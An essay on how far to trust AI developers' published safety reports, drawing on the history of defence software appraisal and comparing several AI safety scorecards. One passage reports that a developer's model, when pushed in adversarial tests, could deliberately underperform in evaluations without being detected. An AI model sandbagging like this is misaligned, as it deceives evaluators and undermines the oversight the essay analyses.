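# How much weight to give AI developers' own reports of their safety practices

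## What AI developers report about safety, and where software appraisal came from

AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish a great deal about how they keep those models safe. They describe the tests they run, the controls they put around a model and the conditions under which they would hold one back. Most of this concerns work inside the company, and few outsiders see the records. The US Department of Defense had a similar problem in the 1980s, when it bought software from contractors whose working habits it could not observe. It turned to appraisal, in which a trained team compares how an organisation works with a written list of practices. Software appraisers have since developed rules about evidence, assessors and ratings, some of which apply to AI better than others.

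A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a short section on how the company used Astra internally before release. OpenAI lists encryption for the stored model, monitoring that pages staff who can stop a run, and an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block internal use. The company then says that workloads without these safeguards "were paused until they could be brought into compliance".

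An outsider can learn from this statement that OpenAI had rules for internal use, that some of its own work did not meet them, and that the company is willing to say publicly that it stopped that work. The admission counts for a little, since a company writing pure advertising would have left it out. But OpenAI gives no number or date and does not say who paused the work, so the sentence could describe three workloads stopped within an hour or three hundred stopped after a month. The outsider also cannot tell how long the workloads ran before anyone noticed, whether some got an exemption, or how OpenAI knows that it found them all.

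Software appraisers would call it an affirmation, which is an oral or written statement that an organisation carries out a practice, made by people in or around that organisation. They would also want an artifact, which is a record the work itself produces, such as a log of the paused workloads.

Statements about a released model are somewhat easier to check than statements about a pause inside the company, because anyone with access to the model can try to repeat a test, while a pause leaves outsiders nothing to repeat. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. But Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that no outsider can confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that a transcript is complete. *Safety Cases We Can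 Check Together* (Tang, 2026) proposes tests that the public can replay.

### Where developers report on themselves

The controls in the Astra card stem from a commitment in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Frameworks typically require certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability threshold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

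That commitment is fairly definite, but many are looser. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. If a developer commits only to consider something, no record could prove that it broke the commitment.

System cards report on particular models, and developers have no common format for them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the leading models and found that developers often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings. Many readers will see only a summary of a card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the Astra card, repeats the list of internal safeguards but omits the paused workloads.

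A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic published its first in February 2026, under version 3 of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company assesses how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given both what they can do and what it does to contain them. Anthropic revised one such judgement in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, raising the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and citing recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can see the change and the reason for it, but the rating is still a self-assessment.

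Developers also answer questionnaires from public graders such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an AI Safety Index, and they increasingly report because a law requires it. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice supply theirs to the EU's AI Office. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation under the California law, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it. Singer and colleagues expect that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation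 and assessment to do this. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

Some regulators can demand information beyond what developers choose to report. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. In the subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, the agency demanded documents on security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials, presumably to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

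Most people who rely on self-reports have no legal power to make developers disclose more. Stelling and colleagues list investors, who want to know their exposure to AI risks, and deployers, businesses that build a model into their products and may inherit its liabilities. Civil society groups use the documents in campaigns. Insurers are not on that list, but an insurer covering a deployer's liability would need the same information. All of these groups read much the same published material as the public graders.

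A voluntary accord may add another reader. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee evaluate the reports. Such an auditor will need a list of things to check and rules for what counts as proof. Software appraisers began working out both in the 1980s.

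### How the Department of Defense came to rate its contractors

Software appraisal began as a response to late software. In *Introduction to Software Process Improvement*, Humphrey (1992), who led much of the work on rating contractors, cites a review of 17 major defence software contracts in which the average schedule of 28 months slipped by another 20. No project finished on time, and one four-year project took seven years. The review was never published, so outsiders have to take even these founding figures on trust. In *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, O'Connell (2000) writes that the defence department, as the buyer, lost money and time because it misjudged which contractors could do the work.

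In 1982 the department formed a task force on its software problems. One result was the Software Engineering Institute, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984. Two years later the Air Force asked the institute for a sound and consistent way to choose the most capable contractors, and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government, joined the effort. According to Humphrey, the team drew on an Air Force evaluation method, IBM's reviews of its own laboratories in the early 1980s, and a maturity scale by the quality consultant Phil Crosby.

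The framework first appeared in June 1987, in Humphrey's *Characterizing the Software Process* (1987). The questionnaire followed in September, when Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987), in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*, set out 101 questions with yes or no answers. A typical one is whether the organisation uses a formal procedure to estimate the size of its software. Of the 101, 85 concern organisation and process, and the answers to these place a contractor on one of five maturity levels:

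| Level | Name | How the organisation works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | It has ill-defined procedures, and projects succeed mainly through the efforts of dedicated people. |
| 2 | Repeatable | It manages costs, schedules and changes by standard methods, and can repeat work of a kind it has done before. |
| 3 | Defined | It has a written process, reviews designs and code, and gives a specific group charge of the process. |
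| 4 | Managed | It measures the process and bases operating decisions on the data. |
| 5 | Optimizing | It uses the data to find the causes of errors and changes the process to prevent them. |

To reach a level, a contractor had to answer yes to at least 80% of the questions for that level and those below it, and to at least 90% of the ones marked as more important. Level 2 had 33 questions, 12 of them marked, so a contractor could answer no to six and still pass if no more than one of the six was marked. Humphrey and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had set the percentages arbitrarily.

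A trained team visited each contractor, normally for at least three working days, rather than relying on answers sent in with the bid. The team asked for material to back up the answers that decided the contractor's level. If it doubted that a group existed, it was to ask for the members' names and the agendas and minutes of recent meetings. Checking answers against evidence is the part of the 1987 method that matters most for AI, and appraisers later developed it into detailed evidence rules.

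By January 1992 the institute had data from 59 sites. Humphrey reports that most projects were at Level 1, the lowest level, and that no site had reached Level 4 or 5. The sites were not a random sample, and most had assessed themselves.

### Improving and awarding contracts

The same questionnaire soon served two conflicting purposes. Organisations used it to find out what they should improve, and buyers used it to award or monitor contracts. In 1987 Humphrey and colleagues called both uses "assessment", but by 1992 Humphrey used *assessment* only for the first and called the second *evaluation*.

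In an assessment, six to eight of the organisation's own software professionals do most of the work, with one or two trained coaches. They typically interview 50 or more people, most of whom are not managers. The results stay confidential and are used to develop a plan of action. Staff have good reason to be frank, because a weakness they hide won't get fixed. An evaluation is closer to an audit. The buyer's team selects projects from a list the bidder submits, reads records, interviews staff and draws up a risk profile. The buyer uses this profile to help choose a contractor, so the bidder can lose the contract if the team finds a weakness.

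Humphrey did not think bidders could exploit this. He argued that well-run projects leave a trail of change reviews, approvals and minutes, which people who have not done the work cannot fake. In the few cases where someone tried, he said, evaluators caught it quickly and began to doubt everything else. His argument about the trail is good, but the record he cites is weaker than it looks, because evaluators can count only the pretences they caught. Eight years later, O'Connell described contractors who distorted their results by being vague, offering unsuitable sample projects and coaching their staff.

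The Software Engineering Institute eventually adopted a single method for both internal improvement and outside judgements of capability, set out in *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001). "Appraisal" became the general word for both uses, though their incentives still differed.

AI self-reports are like assessments in that the developer's own staff write them, but regulators and customers read them as if they were evaluations. They also lack the confidentiality that let software teams be frank at little risk. Stelling and colleagues similarly think that frameworks may be more useful to developers working on their own risk management than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

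### How far the comparison holds

In 1987, a defence buyer had to choose a contractor to write software that did not exist yet. Humphrey and colleagues therefore had the team look at how the contractor ran its current projects, on the premise that software quality depends largely on the process used to produce it. A regulator judging whether a developer will handle its next model safely is in much the same position. Money is also at stake in both cases, because a good rating helped a contractor win work and safety statements help to sell models. Campsie and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model".

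The comparison between software and AI is weaker when it comes to which practices belong on the list. Software had no settled list in 1987 either, when Humphrey and colleagues wrote that "standard, well-accepted measures do not yet exist". But they could borrow cost estimates, change control and reviews from ordinary engineering management, and Humphrey held that such methods worked for software as they did elsewhere. AI developers can also borrow some practices. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and suggest that those fields offer precedents for governance, but that analyzing AI risks may need methods that people are still developing.

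A plainer difference is that AI developers move faster. Humphrey advised organisations to reassess after about 18 months. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three separate days in its first four weeks, and Campsie and colleagues counted four leading developers that released new models in a single week around the start of September 2026. An 18-month-old rating would describe how a developer handled models it may no longer sell.

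Software buyers also eventually found out whether they had judged well, because they could see whether the project arrived on time. Frameworks deal with harms such as AI-enabled biological weapons, and Stelling and colleagues point out that harms on that scale leave little room to learn from accidents. So there may never be good data on whether highly rated developers are safer.

OpenAI reports that when it pushes Astra to evade monitoring, the model can deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The company stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, the finding means that a complete and honestly kept test record could mislead its reader. Defence contractors' software could not distort its results in this way, because it could not recognise its own acceptance test.

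The most practical difference is probably access. The Department of Defense could require the visit in its request for bids, and a contractor who wanted the work had to open its files. No ordinary customer of an AI developer has that much leverage, and public graders have none. The auditors under the White House accord may get more access, but the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who partners with a developer will have closer ties to it than the department's team had to a bidder.

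## How published AI scorecards treat statements without documents

Public graders began assessing developers' safety policies as soon as developers published them. On 27 October 2023 the UK government released a list of 42 good practices for developers of advanced AI, and six leading companies published their safety policies the same day. In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list and found that the companies fell short of it.

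Later scorecards go into more detail, but every grader still has to decide what to accept as evidence, how much credit to give a statement without supporting documents, and how to score a developer that says nothing. Graders have answered these questions quite differently, and their choices can move a developer several places in a ranking.

The broadest scorecard is the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which covers topics from testing to whistleblowing. The study of twelve safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose about their main models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks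 companies against eight promises that most of them made in 2023.

| Scorecard | Companies | Items scored | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators | 0.33 (F) to 2.66 (C+), where an A+ is 4.3 |
| Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | 12 | 65 weighted criteria | 8% to 34% |
| Wan and colleagues (transparency index) | 13 | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 14 to 95 out of 100 |
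| Wang and colleagues (White House commitments) | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 13% to 83% |

Stein-Perlman (2025) used public information to score seven developers on AI Lab Watch, a one-person website. Stein-Perlman had warned readers, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

### Who writes the evidence

For three of the four scorecards in the table, the companies wrote all of the evidence. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. Wan and colleagues used what companies had published or sent in. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

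That is fair between companies, but it means none of the evidence could contradict them. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations. They knew that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there, but their rule was to credit good steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against them.

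The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of sources. Up to 3 June 2026, its staff collected system cards, research papers, results on outside safety benchmarks, news reports and other groups' assessments. They also emailed the developers a 35-question survey on matters that companies publish little about, such as whistleblowing, outside testing before release and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it.

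The staff preferred companies' own documents when available, but used investigative journalism to find practices that companies had not disclosed. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of it. They would have had no reason to do so if they had seen only the policy.

SaferAI has moved in the opposite direction. Its first study, in 2024, counted all public documents, including system cards, but Stelling and colleagues later counted only frameworks. They argue that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a card or research paper may describe something the developer did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of targets. If its current framework does not mention the practice, an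 outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Stelling and colleagues also point out that counting everything could favour large developers, which publish more, and that cards vary too much in detail to be graded consistently.

SaferAI's reasons for leaving out system cards are sensible, and doing so gave it a cleaner comparison of what developers promise. But it also excluded most of the public evidence on whether developers keep those promises. A table of test results in a system card is at least a by-product of testing, so it is closer to an artifact than a promise to test is.

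### What a bare statement earns

In Wan and colleagues' transparency index, a company can earn full marks on an indicator with a statement alone. IBM got the point for disclosing its model's cost by estimating the total at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, and did not have to show any accounts. A company that does not have a figure also gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that does. A company that declines to answer gets nothing. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic's entry is a standard sentence saying that the information is proprietary.

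This is reasonable for a transparency index, which is meant to record whether a company has told the public something. A high score, such as IBM's 95, shows that a company answers questions, so readers go wrong if they take it as a sign of good practice.

Stelling and colleagues use a finer scale. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information and 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm commitments score higher than hedged ones, but a developer can reach the top of the scale without producing any records.

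The descriptions of the upper steps are a little misleading on this point. A score of 75% requires that "implementation appears thorough with minor gaps remaining", and 90% requires that it appear complete and mature. A policy document can show that a policy is thorough, but not how fully it has been implemented.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that they check whether a framework describes a process, but cannot tell whether the process is any good. A developer could score well on capability thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model, or score well on auditing and then hire an auditor who lacks the expertise. They also warn that a developer with strong safety practices but thin documents will score too low, while one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them will score too high. They write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent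 audits.

Wang and colleagues are the strictest about unsupported statements. They wanted company documents sufficient to show that a company had met each part of a commitment, and they rejected several companies' own claims of success. Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, towards the commitment on outside reporting, but got no point because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the commitment to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and looked for sharing beyond that.

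Even here, though, Wang and colleagues penalised vague statements rather than missing documents. A company usually got the point if it described the right practice in enough detail. Anthropic, for example, earned the point for a programme to detect insider threats because its security standard indicates that it has one, although it offered no further evidence.

The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weight for statements and lets its reviewers decide how to judge the evidence. But it concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given what is at stake. Some reviewers were more sceptical than that. Four developers without a safety framework got slightly higher grades for having signed safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as generic.

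Some of the index's indicators also reward participation. Five of the ten indicators under information sharing concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice, reporting to the G7's scheme for AI developers, or answering the institute's survey. A developer therefore gets some credit for answering the survey before anyone checks whether its answers are true.

The G7 scheme has its own comparative study, published in September 2025 by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. According to the Future of Life Institute, the study synthesises what developers submitted. It is therefore a useful guide to how they describe their risk management, but it is still based on self-reports.

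Survey answers can also count against the company that gives them. OpenAI was the only developer to disclose how outside testing fits with internal use of its models, and it said that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute's recommendations for OpenAI now include evaluating risks before broad internal use. The other eight developers, which had not disclosed this information, did not get that recommendation, though nothing suggests that they all test earlier.

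### What silence earns

The protection of model weights is a good test of how graders treat silence, because companies have some reason not to disclose their security measures. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on the commitment to protect model weights if they found no adequate document, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The average score is 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The two figures differ only because Palantir has zero in the first and full marks in the second. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may protect their weights well and publish nothing, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

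The Future of Life Institute avoided the question by leaving out what companies spend on protecting weights, which they rarely disclose. It looked instead at how they assess the cyber risks of their models. This approach does not penalize developers for silence, but readers of the grades learn nothing about weight protection, which the institute itself calls critical.

Wan and colleagues asked the companies, and 8 of the 13 disclosed some measures against theft. They attribute the improvement over the White House study partly to new disclosures that companies made for the transparency index. IBM, for instance, scored zero on weight security in the White House study, which used documents from before 2025, but earned the theft-prevention point after writing its own report for the index. IBM may have tightened its security in the meantime, or it may just have answered a question nobody had asked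 it before.

Companies that write their own reports also score much higher. Seven did so for the 2025 index and averaged 54 points, while the other six, for which the researchers searched public documents, averaged 25. Part of the gap must come from the kind of company that agrees to take part. To get some idea of how much, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use. The companies that wrote their own reports led there too, but only by 4.6 points to 3.5, which suggests that much of the remaining gap comes from the chance to make new statements. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Anthropic did not write one and still scored 46, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all did.

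A zero can also mean that the searchers missed something. Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search for those six companies. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company, and the human team found information the agent had missed on 8. All 13 companies then had a chance to respond to their draft scores, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of 41. Without this step, a scorecard will mark some companies down for lacking documents that exist.

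Companies can also decline to take part, as Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple did in 2025. They have no score, which they probably prefer to a low one. Fewer companies now seem to want to take part. The online summary of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

Companies that disclose nothing usually get a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, but reviewers interpreted the lack of disclosure differently. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. The Future of Life Institute also gave reviewers background on Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary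 policies as American companies do. A missing policy document may therefore be weaker evidence about DeepSeek than about OpenAI.

### From evidence to a single grade

Seven outside experts graded developers for the AI Safety Index. Each expert gave every developer a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, with no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The winter grades in the table come from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

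| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
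| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Small differences between the letter grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. One sentence in the 2026 report still gives it a C+, but its score is below the 2.3 required for that grade. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also reported a C.

The five developers that answered the survey hold the top five places, but outsiders cannot work out how much answering affected their grades, because the institute keeps the individual grades confidential and the reviewers chose their own weights. The top three also led in the winter edition, and a company that takes safety seriously is probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh, but reviewers also criticised its chatbot for generating sexual images of minors, and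 the institute had just added an indicator on serious incidents.

The other scorecards are easier to analyse. Stelling and colleagues weight criteria by importance and give equal weight to four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They publish the reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, at 24%. The median is 18%. A developer that copied the best passage on every criterion from its rivals would score 54%, so even the best available promises cover only about half of what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain.

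Anthropic's score predates version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Those ratings are a good starting point for readers who want to know what a developer promises today.

Wan and colleagues simply add up the points. The average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and many became stricter, so the fall exaggerates any change in the companies. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information, which is better evidence of decline. OpenAI, for example, named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

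Wang and colleagues also count every indicator equally, so commitments with many indicators affect the score far more than those with few. Public reporting has seven of the 30 indicators and rewards for reporting flaws have two, so a company can get nearly a quarter of the total by publishing the right documents. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which helped give that commitment the highest average, 92%.

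A reader who wants to discount unsupported statements can recalculate the scores on these three scorecards without the points that rest on a company's word. Few of SaferAI's points would remain. Nobody can do this with the AI Safety Index, although it is the only one of the four that uses news reports and outside tests.

### Meta and Google DeepMind on five scorecards

The two developers show how far a ranking can depend on these choices. Wan et al. and Wang et al. each graded Google as a whole.

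| Scorecard | Evidence | Meta | Google DeepMind or Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework only | 21% | 20% |
| Stein-Perlman | Public information on what developers do | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute | Public documents, news, outside tests, survey | 1.32 (D+) | 2.01 (C) |
| Wan and colleagues | Company disclosures, including new ones | 31 | 41 |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' public documents | 67% | 77% |

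Meta's lead in the first row is small enough to count as a tie. Averaging the four dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues publish gives about 21.3% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind. On AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind was 15 points ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments. Meta's framework sets out how its models might lead to catastrophe and says more about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also consider research and system cards, where Google DeepMind has published more.

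It is hard to say exactly how much of that 16-point swing comes from the evidence, because nobody has scored the same questions twice, once from the frameworks and once from everything public. The scorecards also cover different questions. One of AI Lab Watch's categories was planning for dangerous capabilities that might appear soon, for which Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0%. A developer might have thought carefully about this but written little about it in its framework.

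The AI Safety Index offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C-, a gap of one step on the grading scale. The gap is also one step in governance, but two to four steps in the remaining four domains. On current harms, for example, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D-. Reviewers in that domain could consider benchmark results and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

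So the two groups of graders came fairly close to agreeing when they looked at much the same documents, and most of Google DeepMind's lead appears when reviewers look beyond the framework. This is a rough test, because the domains differ in subject as well as in evidence, and the 2026 reviewers saw newer versions of both frameworks. But it suggests that the disagreement over Meta is mostly about which evidence to count rather than how to read it.

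In the two remaining scorecards, a few statements are enough to create a gap between companies. Google's ten-point lead over Meta in the White House study comes from three of the 30 indicators: limiting who can reach the weights, reporting on risks to society, and giving its trust and safety team real authority. Meta could have closed that gap with three more documents. In the transparency index, Meta scores 75% on basic information about its model and Google scores 0%, but Google scores 40% on the safeguards built into the model and Meta scores 0%.

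Four of the five scorecards put Google ahead, but their results are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and SaferAI's indicators. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the first transparency index, and two of them also worked on the 2025 edition. The scorecards also all depend heavily on the same published documents, so a false statement in a Google document could have raised the company's score on all of them.

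## How far self-assessments overstate, and what changes that

Public graders cannot tell how many of AI developers' statements about their safety practices are false or too generous. Researchers and auditors in software and cybersecurity have come closer by comparing organisations' assessments of their own practices with outsiders' assessments. Self-assessment inflation is the amount by which an organisation's rating of itself exceeds the outsiders' rating. It varies widely. In some comparisons the organisation rated itself lower than the outsiders did, and in one it scored itself 246 points higher on a 313-point scale.

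### Assessments with little to gain

The oldest data come from the Software Engineering Institute's first five years of assessments, from 1987 to 1991. Humphrey reports that 13 sites, with 63 projects, were assessed with the institute's help, while 46 sites, with 233 projects, assessed themselves. A difference in maturity levels between the two groups does not necessarily mean that the self-assessments were inflated.

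That would be a mistake, because the institute's sites were probably better than average. It concentrated on organisations whose software mattered most to the Department of Defense or that it judged to be doing advanced work. If its sites were one level better than the others, and the others overrated themselves by one level, the two groups would have the same ratings and the comparison would not reveal the inflation.

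The label "self-assessment" is also a little misleading. A self-assessment team needed one or two members trained in the institute's method, and Humphrey says that both groups were validated to the same degree. The teams that had the institute's help were also mostly made up of the organisation's own staff, so neither group supplies a true outside rating.

Kitson and Masters, who analysed the combined results for the institute in 1992, put 12% of the organisations at Level 2 and 7% at Level 3, leaving 81% at Level 1. So 11 of the 59 sites were above the lowest level. Even if all 11 had assessed themselves, 35 of the 46 self-assessed sites must have given themselves the lowest rating.

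Some of those 35 may have exaggerated and still failed to reach Level 2, since Level 1 includes everything from chaotic organisations to ones that just miss Level 2. But organisations determined to look good would not have produced this result. The organisations assessed had little reason to try to look good, because the results were confidential.

A better test is to have an insider and an outsider rate the same work. *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, uses data from a 1996 assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. The assessment was part of the trials for SPICE, a project to write an international standard for software assessment. It covered 15 processes, such as writing requirements and reviewing colleagues' work, in projects that employed 50 people.

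For each process, one internal and one external assessor interviewed staff together and took separate notes. Each then rated the practices, before the two discussed them, on a four-point scale from "not adequate" to "fully adequate". The internal assessors had five days of training and did not rate projects they had worked on.

The two assessors agreed perfectly on four of the 15 processes. On six, their agreement fell short of the minimum that El Emam and colleagues had set, and on three of those six, one assessor consistently gave higher ratings than the other. The insider gave higher ratings than the outsider for quality assurance and for how the organisation defined its process. But for maintenance, the insider, who was the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower ratings.

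This suggests possible inflation in two of the 15 processes and possible understatement in one. Even the two are doubtful, because the same external assessor rated both and may have been strict. On quality assurance, the insider defended the higher rating by citing inside information that the staff had not mentioned in the interview. El Emam and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards the organisation. But an insider who gives credit for a practice they know to be real is not inflating the rating, and an outsider can't tell the difference without seeing a record.

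The aircraft study covered one assessment at one company. It also measured only how generously an insider reads the evidence, because both assessors heard the same answers and could inspect the same documents. An organisation that writes its own report can also choose what evidence anyone sees. AI developers have a great deal of freedom to do this, and the study could not detect the effects.

Experienced assessors did not think insiders' bias mattered much. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) describes a survey at a 1996 SPICE meeting in which 26 assessors judged how strongly 23 factors affect the reliability of an assessment. Whether the assessors were internal or external ranked last, with only three respondents rating its influence as high. But the respondents had in mind trained people following a set method, so their answers are weak evidence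 about a company that fills in a form with no outside assessor present.

### When a high rating wins contracts

By 2002 contractors had a financial incentive to show a high maturity level. The institute had turned Humphrey's framework into the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM, in 1991, and the Department of Defense expected contractors on major systems to be at Level 3 or the equivalent. Bidders below that level had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. According to Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims*, 86 organisations said they were at Level 5, while only one had reached it in 1993.

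Some of that increase must be real, because the institute's published profile grew from 156 organisations to 1,638 in the same period and many companies had spent years working their way up the scale. But claims of Level 5 grew about eight times as fast as the profile, and buyers had no easy way to check them.

The institute authorised lead assessors, who sent in their results, but it did not award the levels itself and kept the results confidential. A spokesman told Route Fifty that the institute could confirm only that an authorised assessor and a trained team had done an assessment. Because the model was in the public domain, other organisations had also devised their own appraisals based on it, so two companies at "Level 5" might have passed quite different assessments.

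A contractor could also mislead a buyer with a genuine rating. Lloyd Mosemann, a former Air Force official who had moved to a large contractor, said virtually every big defence contractor had at least one unit at Level 4 or above. Less mature units still wrote most of the department's software, mainly because the officials in charge did not insist that the highly rated unit do the work.

In *Maintain control*, an editorial on the same dispute, Temin advised buyers to ask when a vendor had earned its rating, and whether the developers who earned it still worked there and would work on the project. A reader of a safety framework can similarly ask which models the AI developer applied it to, when, and whether the team that did the work still exists.

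None of this measures how inflated contractors' ratings were in 2002. No list exists of contractors that claimed Level 5 but turned out to be at Level 2, partly because of the institute's confidentiality.

### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

The data from cybersecurity are better. Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must meet the 110 requirements of a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so the worst possible score is −203.

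Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a contractor first scores itself by reviewing its own security plans. The department assigns the result a confidence level of "Low" because it is "a self-generated score". Department staff carry out the next grade of assessment, Medium. This is sensible because it lets a buyer use a self-report without mistaking it for stronger evidence.

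In 2019, an outside security firm published the results of its assessments of contractors. None met every requirement, and on average they had implemented only 39% of the controls. These companies knew about the rules and wanted to comply, so contractors in general were probably doing worse.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found similar problems when it audited ten academic and research contractors. Five lacked automated controls on removable media such as USB sticks. Four left long-unused user accounts active, three were slow to find or fix vulnerabilities, two did not encrypt workstation hard drives, and one had no plan for responding to an incident. Their contracts required these protections. The audit doesn't convert the failures into points, so it shows the direction of the gap but not its size.

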